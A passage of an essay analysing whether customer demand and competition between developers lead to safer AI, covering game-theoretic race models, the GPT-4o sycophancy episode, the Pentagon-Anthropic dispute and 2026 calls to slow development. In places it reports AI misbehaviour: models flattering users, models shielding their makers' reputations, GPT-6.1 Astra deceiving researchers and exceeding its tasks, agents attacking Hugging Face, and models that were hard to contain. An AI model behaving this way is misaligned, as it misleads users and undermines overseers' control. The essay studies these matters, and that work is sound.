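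| 200 | 50 | 200 | 250 |

The client's best choice is 100 examples. If each accident costs the client twice as much, the best choice rises to about 141 examples, which reduces accidents by only about 29 percent.

The target includes the training the provider has already done. If the target is 100 of the client's own examples and the provider's training is worth 60 of them, the client adds only 40. If the provider's training is worth 120, the client adds none.

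Competition between clients can push this target above the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, and it ignores their losses when it decides how much to invest. Suppose five clients sell fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and each has a target of 100. The best target for industry profit would be about 65, and the best for the companies and their customers together would be about 104, though that second figure leaves out any direct harm that accidents do to customers. If the products were more alike, the clients would exceed that level too.

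Adding competitors does not always make products safer. With only two clients in the same market, each would have a target of about 121, because each would sell more and so gain more from avoiding accidents. But a provider with more clients has more reason to invest, since one round of training makes all their products safer.

The provider may still invest too little because it has to share the gains. Suppose it has half the bargaining power and charges a flat fee, and the value of its training to clients grows with the square root of the number of examples. It would then buy a quarter of the examples that would maximize industry profit. As long as clients add training of their own, this doesn't make the products less safe, but it wastes money because each client pays separately for work the provider could have done once for all.

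Tsoy also examines what governments could do:

| Policy | Effect on safety training | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for clients | Increases it if the standard is above their target | Some clients may stop using the model |
| Minimum standard for the provider | Increases the total only if the provider's training alone goes beyond the clients' target | A strict standard may drive the provider out of the market |
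| Higher fines for accidents | Increases it; doubling *b* raises the target from 100 to about 141 | Lower profits and perhaps slower adoption |
| Subsidies for safety training | Increases it; halving *λ* also raises the target to about 141 | Uses public money |

In this model, a minimum standard never reduces the total amount of safety training. Moving existing accident costs from clients to the provider makes no difference, because the provider raises its fees to cover them. These results assume the government enforces its rules perfectly.

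Tsoy's model covers errors common enough for more training data to reduce them predictably, such as toxic replies and unqualified legal advice. He excludes catastrophic risks, so his results are encouraging for the safety that businesses need from a chatbot, but they don't support Russell's larger claim that economic incentives will also lead developers to solve the problem of controlling very capable machines.

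### Harm to people who are not customers

In Tsoy's formula, *b* includes only the costs that the client pays. If the client pays for a quarter of the harm from each accident and outsiders suffer the rest, it will still train on 100 examples. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would train on 200. If outsiders suffer all the harm, the client has no financial reason to train at all.

As members of the public, customers have some interest in preventing a disaster that could affect everyone, but each customer's share is tiny. Suppose a safeguard would remove a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster that does $100 billion of damage to a country of 300 million people. The safeguard is worth $10 million a year, or about 3 cents per person. If the developer has 10 million customers and each pays 3 cents, it collects about $300,000. Even that is optimistic, because a customer who refuses to pay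 gets the same protection as long as the others pay.

Companies' reports suggest that they pay much more attention to harms that could cost them money than to other harms. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these disclosures with 1,901 incidents involving the companies' AI systems. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 percent of harms to social systems, such as damage to the news media or democratic processes.

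Two incidents involving Google show the difference. In November 2024, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already described that type of risk to investors. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet didn't mention that type of risk in its filings before or after the incident.

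These figures are only a rough guide to how much companies spend on preventing each kind of harm, because a company might work on a problem without telling investors, and almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI. But the gap between 67 and 2 percent is large, and we would expect such a gap if companies mainly worry about harms they will have to pay for.

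### Safety that buyers cannot see

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. His example was used cars, where Americans call a bad one a "lemon". The same thing could happen with AI. Imagine that half of the systems on the market are safe and half are not:

| System | Cost to supply | Value to a fully informed buyer |
|---|---|---|
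| Safe | 80 | 100 |
| Unsafe | 30 | 40 |

If buyers can't tell safe systems from unsafe ones, they will pay no more than the average value of 70. Developers of safe systems lose money at that price, so they leave the market or stop spending on safety. Buyers notice that only unsafe systems are left and won't pay more than 40. Nobody can sell them a safe system, even though many of them would gladly have paid 90 for one.

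People learn something about AI systems by using them. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Of those who used Anthropic's Claude, 76 percent placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 percent of those who knew of it but didn't use it. Part of this difference is probably due to people choosing assistants they already trust.

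Customers also learn little about rare failures from experience. If a chatbot does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a person who has 1,000 conversations a year has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it that year. A developer whose chatbot has a billion conversations a day could find 100,000 examples daily. The developer therefore knows far more about these failures than its customers do, as in Akerlof's example.

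Some customers might ask a chatbot about the company that made it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers discussed 206 negative news stories with 21 models from seven companies. Some models played down their own makers' controversies. In one of the most favourable answers, an OpenAI model told the user not to "boycott, blame, or materially reduce" their use of the company's products.

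Independent tests are a better source, and a buyer can now look up how often different agents cheat. A trustworthy label would be simpler still. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. On average, they bid close to the financially optimal amount, though those who chose the personalised AI service, and so put their data at risk, bid too much. This suggests that people will pay for protection if they can be sure of getting it. But the label in the experiment was perfect, and no tester can honestly guarantee that a real AI system will never fail.

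### When users like what harms them

Better information doesn't help if people prefer the harmful product. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model much more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model encouraged people's doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse.

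ChatGPT's users can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update added these ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Together with other changes, the ratings weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy under control.

OpenAI then tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the results of its other tests looked good. It trusted the users and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem obvious. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday and later admitted that releasing the update had been the wrong decision.

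Customer feedback therefore helped both cause and reveal the problem. The company reacted quickly because the flattery had become so extreme that people noticed. A milder version might have stayed in use much longer.

Sycophancy extended beyond one bad update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases on average.

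Cheng and colleagues then studied the effects of this flattery. They randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI model. People who used the sycophantic model felt about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9 percent higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. A company that trained its model only on such ratings would make the model worse for its users and for the people they had quarrelled with.

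The experiment measured what people said they would do after a single conversation, and some may have changed their minds later. But OpenAI's customers have also shown that they value a model's warmth. When the company replaced GPT-4o a few months after the sycophancy episode, many users protested. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly brought the model back for paying users. In October 2025 he promised a new version with a personality closer to "what people liked about" GPT-4o.

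These users were asking for the ordinary GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of their campaign, notes that some of them strongly object to being described as addicts or victims of sycophancy. They may be right about their own lives, but a developer can't easily tell from its sales which customers benefit from a friendly chatbot and which are becoming dependent on it, since both keep paying.

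### What buyers and investors have done

People say they will pay for some kinds of protection. In a June 2026 survey, Zou asked users to choose between hypothetical AI subscriptions that differed in price and data handling. From their choices, she estimated that people would pay $11.20 a month to stop humans from reading their conversations, more than they would pay to stop the company from training its models on them. They would pay more when the conversation was sensitive.

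That is a lot of money for a consumer subscription, although people often overstate what they would pay when the choice is hypothetical. Privacy is also a favourable case for Russell's argument because the customer bears the harm and already understands it. The survey provides little evidence of what people would pay for a lower chance that a model helps someone else build a weapon.

Trust doesn't guarantee sales either. In a survey by Zou, who works at a company called Profound, 59 percent of those who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness put Claude higher. But only 7 percent of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58 percent for ChatGPT. Nearly everyone worried about privacy, but whether they acted on that worry depended more on how much they knew about a company's data policy than on how worried they were.

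Share prices are also evidence, since investors should sell when they expect an unsafe system to lose customers. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports that shares in five American financial companies did an average of 21 percent worse than expected after AI incidents. That would be a powerful incentive if it were typical. But one disastrous case can dominate an average of five, and the companies might have been in trouble for other reasons.

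A larger study, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), found much less. It used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to test whether companies' exposure to different AI risks affected their stock returns. Only exposure to misinformation risk had a consistent effect. The study links this effect to news about government policy, so investors may have been thinking about regulators more than customers.

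Allmendinger and colleagues also cite research showing that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. Investors may have allowed for the risk in advance, in which case the share price was already lower before anything went wrong. So the fall in the share price after an incident is an unreliable measure of how much money the company loses by being unsafe.

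### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A customer can also punish a developer for being too cautious. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and the negotiations failed, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

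Anthropic lost the contract on 27 February 2026, and OpenAI took its place with a deal worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*). The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so defence contractors would have to certify that they weren't using its models in their Pentagon work (Fortune, 2026).

The label threatened to cost Anthropic far more than the contract. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, who told a court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic's lawyer said at a hearing that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about continuing to work with the company, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions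 at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. Anthropic had a strong reason to stress the damage because it was asking the court for urgent help, but contractors who depend on the Pentagon would be nervous about using a supplier it had blacklisted.

The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. It had used two laws, and in August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against it on one of them. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld its designation of Anthropic under the other, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Two of the three judges accepted that continuing to use Claude in the Pentagon's systems could be a risk to national security. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's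 *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

One can reasonably think that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to use military technology. Whoever was right, the incentive was the opposite of the one Russell described. The customer was the government, not the people Anthropic's limits were meant to protect, and it wanted fewer limits. The government could also do much more than an ordinary customer, which can only take its own business elsewhere.

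Many consumers took Anthropic's side. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, analysed estimates from the research company Sensor Tower for the days around the dispute. On 28 February, 295 percent more Americans removed ChatGPT from their phones than the day before, and one-star reviews rose by 775 percent. Claude's American downloads rose by 51 percent that day, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. On 2 March, it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

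This is some of the best evidence that consumers will act on harms that mostly affect other people. But the effect on OpenAI was small. ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13 percent on the Saturday, but Lee found that they were soon only 2 percent below the previous week's level. A boycott could transform the smaller company's business with little effect on the larger one, because ChatGPT had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude. If 1 percent of ChatGPT's mobile users had switched, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by 60 percent.

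The dispute also wasn't the only reason for Claude's rise. 9to5Mac pointed out that Claude had entered the App Store's top ten two weeks earlier, after a Super Bowl campaign that criticised advertisements in ChatGPT. Lee's figures cover only the first few days. In Zou's June survey, ChatGPT was still the main assistant of more than eight times as many people as Claude.

### Which harms customers can prevent

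Customer demand improves safety most when the buyer suffers the harm, notices it quickly, knows which product caused it and can switch to another. The table shows how these conditions apply to several kinds of harm.

| Harm | Who suffers | Whether the buyer would notice | Effect of customer demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes the buyer's files | The buyer | Usually, and quickly | Strong pressure for safety |
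| An assistant leaks private conversations | The buyer | Often only after the leak | Useful if buyers have a label they can trust |
| A chatbot encourages a bad decision | The buyer and people close to them | Often not | Can make the product worse |
| A model helps a stranger make a biological weapon | Potentially everyone | Not before the attack | Very weak, and the stranger wants the help |
| A developer loses control of a highly capable model | Potentially everyone | Possibly not until it is too late | Very weak |

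Russell's examples of the hotel booking and the cooked cat belong in the first row of the table. Customer demand is probably enough to deal with most harms of that kind, especially when the buyer is a business that can test several models before choosing one. Customers will also pay for some research that is useful for other rows, since an agent that reliably follows instructions is easier to control. But a developer may need much more research to control a far more capable system than to sell a dependable coding agent, and its customers have little reason to pay for the additional research.

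## How competition between developers affects safety

A developer that pays for safety research its customers don't want may fall behind its rivals. In 2019, Russell left open whether the pressure to win a race was stronger than the pressure to be careful. Which pressure is stronger depends on how much a developer gives up by being careful and how much it would gain by finishing first.

### The safety tax

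The safety tax is the money, time or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer. The financial cost can be modest, as it was when OpenAI trained InstructGPT. A developer gives up performance when it leaves dangerous material out of a model's training or makes the model refuse some requests. In a race, the lost time often matters most, because rivals can use it to catch up. A six-week delay does little harm to a company that leads by a year, but a company whose nearest rival is a month behind could lose its lead.

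The company that finishes first can sign up customers, collect their data and attract investors. It can also use its best model to help build the next one, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A developer can therefore benefit from being first even if it never sells the model.

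### A race between two firms

In this invented example, two firms are racing to build a system worth 100 to whichever finishes first and nothing to the other. Each firm can test its system fully or cut the tests short. If both test fully, each wins half the time, and there is a 2 percent chance of a disaster that leaves no prize for anyone. If only one cuts them short, it wins 80 percent of the time, but the chance of disaster rises to 10 percent. If both do, each again wins half the time, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent.

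A firm's expected payoff is its chance of winning, times the chance of avoiding disaster, times 100. A firm that cuts testing alone therefore gets:

0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72

The table shows one firm's payoff in each case.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests fully | 49 | 18 |
| Firm cuts testing | 72 | 40 |

Each firm does better by cutting safety, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cut, and each gets 40 instead of the 49 it would have had if neither had cut. Disaster is also ten times as likely. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if both firms know the risks exactly and neither is unusually reckless.

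The result depends on how much speed a firm gains by cutting testing. If being the only firm to cut testing raised its chance of winning to just 54 percent, its payoff would be 48.6, slightly less than the 49 it gets from testing. Testing would also be the better choice if its rival cut testing. A faster way to test could therefore make both firms safer without changing their goals.

The firms would also behave differently if a disaster cost them more than the prize. Suppose it costs each of them an extra *D*. When the rival tests, testing is the better choice if:

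49 − 0.02*D* > 72 − 0.1*D*

Let *D* be what a disaster would cost each firm. If its rival tests, a firm does better by testing when *D* is above 287.5. If its rival cuts testing, the threshold is 220. Both firms therefore cut testing when *D* is below 220, both test when it is above 287.5, and in between one tests and the other cuts. For testing to be the better choice whatever the rival does, a disaster would have to cost each firm almost three times what it could gain by winning. Few companies could pay that much, which is a problem for liability law.

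### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a more general model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

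A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity". A team doesn't mind which team succeeds if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Two firms can have high enmity without disliking each other. In the two-firm example, enmity is 1 because a firm gets nothing whether the other firm wins or there is a disaster. If each firm also lost *D* in a disaster, enmity would fall to 100/(100 + *D*), or about 0.26 when *D* is 287.5.

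Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own. They start with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than letting another team win, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*, because the team wins one time in *n*, and its AI is then more dangerous by *ε*. The gain equals the cost when:

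*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, and enmity and *μ* both equal to 1, *s* is one half, so the race has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster.

A team that knows only its own capability will take bigger risks if it is weak. If the teams instead know everyone's capability, the race is between the strongest two. When the leader is ahead by Δ, its rival can overtake it only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. The rival has no reason to do this as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*. A bigger lead therefore lets the leader be safer.

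The table shows the chance of disaster for different numbers of teams when *μ* is 1, calculated from these formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. The danger falls when capability matters more (a higher *μ*), because a team then gains less by skimping on safety. For two teams with an enmity of 1, raising *μ* from 1 to 2 lowers the risk to 0, 33 or 42 percent, depending on what the teams know. Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals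 than against one.

Surprisingly, teams in this model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, since a team that learns it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks. This may not count against disclosure laws, which mainly reveal what precautions a company takes and what went wrong. Rivals need that kind of information to trust an agreement, and the model doesn't let teams make agreements. Regulators might still be wise to keep some details about unreleased AI models confidential.

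The model is useful mainly for showing which changes make a race more or less dangerous. Its percentages are not forecasts, because the model has only one race with one winner, and each team chooses its safety level only once.

### Later models

Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, studied races that last for many rounds. They found that private and public interests conflict only under some conditions, and that the length of the race matters a great deal. If a race can be won quickly, companies that ignore safety tend to win, which harms society, and regulation can help. In a long race with small risks, however, society can do better if companies take more risks, because excessive caution delays the benefits. A rule that suits a short race could therefore do harm in a long one.

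*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that each divide their spending between safety and performance. In this model, a government could make disaster as unlikely as it liked by giving one developer a large enough subsidy. This fits the earlier result that a team with a big lead can take more safety precautions. But the government would have to choose the right developer and then control a company that no longer had serious rivals.

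### What makes cooperation more likely

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the payoffs in the two-firm example.

| Condition | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A firm expects its rival to be careful | The probability that the rival tests |
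| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both are careful | 49 |
| Low exposure | A firm loses little if only it is careful | 18 |
| Low advantage | A firm gains little if only it is careless | 72 |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if both are careless | 40 |

In the example, trust alone is not enough to make a firm test, because even a firm that is certain its rival will test gets more by cutting testing. Suppose a penalty reduces the payoff for cutting testing while the rival tests from 72 to 45. A firm now does better to test if its rival does, but it gets only 18 if it tests alone, so it has to be about 85 percent sure that the rival will test. If testing alone paid 36, it would have to be only 50 percent sure. A careful company might get that higher payoff if it had loyal customers or a government contract that rewarded safety.

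Askell and colleagues also recommend correcting mistaken beliefs. Some companies may underestimate the danger or overestimate how much their interests conflict. Others may care too much about beating a rival and too little about what they would gain in absolute terms.

Repeated races give developers another reason to cooperate. Developers release several models a year, so a firm that cuts corners on safety now can expect its rival to do the same next time. In the example, a firm that cuts corners gains 23 once and then loses 9 in every later round. If each round is worth a fraction *δ* as much as the one before, a firm does at least as well by cooperating when *δ* is at least 23/32, or about 72 percent. This assumes that rivals notice the cheating and that there will be later rounds. There may be none if one company gains a permanent lead.

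### Antitrust law

Companies that want to cooperate on safety must also obey antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can usually share information about hazards or write a safety standard together. But an agreement to delay their products resembles a cartel restricting supply, and a good purpose is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work.

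In September 2026, four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint is based on the companies' own public statements. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company wouldn't wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports the claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers. Public support for the same idea doesn't necessarily mean the companies made an agreement, but the case suggests that a real agreement would quickly be challenged in court.

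AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce questions whether companies need an exemption, since existing law may already allow genuine, narrow safety cooperation (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

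Suspicion of a private agreement to slow down is reasonable, because the agreement could also protect the leading companies from competition. Congress could avoid much of this problem by passing a law that limits the pace of development. Companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring with one another, and legislators would set the terms in public.

### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that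 they didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

The employees who signed the statement risked little. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes figures showing that 546 of Anthropic's 5,567 employees, about 10 percent, had signed by that evening. Even so, the statement may have increased trust, because people at rival companies now know how many others share their concern. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing.

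Amodei (2026) published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about controlling dangerous ones, but he argued that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

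Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Outside evaluators could help rivals trust each other, because they would no longer have to take a company's word that it was being cautious.

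The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Anthropic within a day that AI development should slow down, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Russell objected that aircraft makers have to pass their tests however long that takes. Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might want a slowdown to protect its lead. That motive doesn't explain why its rivals agreed, but they promised nothing specific, so their support is weak evidence of what they would give up.

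Pressure from investors and the government went the other way. AI shares fell after the executives' statements. On 29 September, technology leaders met President Trump at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic became more worried during the autumn. In early September, the release of GPT-6 Astra fuelled a debate inside OpenAI about how fast the race could safely go, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published on 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at both companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control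 in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

These fears are some of the best evidence that competition is making AI more dangerous. The employees know the unreleased models better than outsiders do, and many own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. Their companies had held back the strongest models but had kept building them.

### What restraint cost

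Several developers did hold back or limit a model in 2026, though not always by choice.

| Developer | What happened | Who decided | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June | US government | Several weeks without its best models on sale |
| OpenAI | Delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and restricted access to it | US government | A slower and narrower launch |
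| OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September | OpenAI | A few weeks without a planned upgrade |
| Moonshot | Removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October | Moonshot | A lower score on a hacking test |
| Anthropic | Delayed training its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models in November | Anthropic | At least six weeks, and some lost sales |

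OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Customers would have disliked all of this, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to be careful. It also lost fairly little by withholding the model, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

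Moonshot, a Chinese company, had less to gain from its customers. It publishes its models' weights, so it can't withdraw a model that criminals misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, published by The Next Web in October 2026, reports that removing the cyberattack material reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model could still do a lot of damage. The reduction helps potential victims more than the people who use the model.

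Anthropic went further in November. It delayed training its next model from that month until at least January to improve security and alignment. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, it also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to develop more capable ones.

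This waiting period addresses a problem that delaying release does not. A company that keeps a model to itself loses sales, but it can still use the model to build a better one, and may even have more computing power to do so. If every developer kept its best models internal, the public would see fewer dangerous products, but the race between developers would continue as fast as before.

The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei had recommended, and The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer inadequate. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once full recursive self-improvement begins. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18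 months. Only the longer wait comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. These figures are upper limits because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

Amodei thinks competition can also reward restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy one another's good practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. This incentive is plausible because good researchers are scarce and can choose where to work.

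Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea of developers competing on safety but worries that job candidates may praise a safety practice just to get hired. He also thinks Anthropic's own standards are far too low. Amodei admits that a company does more to raise other companies' standards when it is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Competition to match Anthropic's safety practices could therefore come with faster development of dangerous systems.

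### Rivalry between countries

American companies often object that if they slow down, China will overtake them. This risk depends on the size of their lead. According to Parekh, Amodei notes that American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, but it could use up half of a three-month lead over another American company. The shortest delays therefore reduce a developer's lead over American rivals proportionally more than its lead over China, and domestic law could deal with much of the problem among American companies.

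A year's delay could eliminate the whole American lead unless China slowed down too. Amodei wants tighter export controls on chips to preserve that lead while the two countries negotiate. The controls might allow more time for negotiation, but they could also make an agreement harder to reach. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic". China would have good reason to refuse a deal that kept it behind the United States.

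The US and Chinese governments would both lose if someone lost control of a very capable system, so an agreement is possible in principle. Some experts suggest a treaty like those on nuclear weapons, in which each side can check that the other is complying. In September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Moonshot's decision about cyberattack material shows that a leading Chinese company will give up a little for safety without a treaty.

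### Whether the race is overstated

Some evidence suggests that the race is less intense than its participants claim. In August 2026, frontier development looked half-paused to Siegler (2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*), although no company had formally agreed to slow down. The lull ended in September, when OpenAI released several new models. A more lasting reason to doubt the race's intensity is that the winner rarely takes the whole market. Anthropic led by many measures in 2026, but ChatGPT remained far more popular than Claude in Zou's survey.

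Suppose that in the two-firm example the winner gets 55 and the loser gets 45, instead of 100 and nothing. A firm that cut testing while the other did not would then get 47.7, less than the 49 it gets when both test, so neither firm would have a reason to race. But if the winner got 60 and the loser 40, a firm would once again gain by cutting testing, though only slightly. Even a fairly small advantage for the winner can therefore be enough to lead both firms to cut testing.

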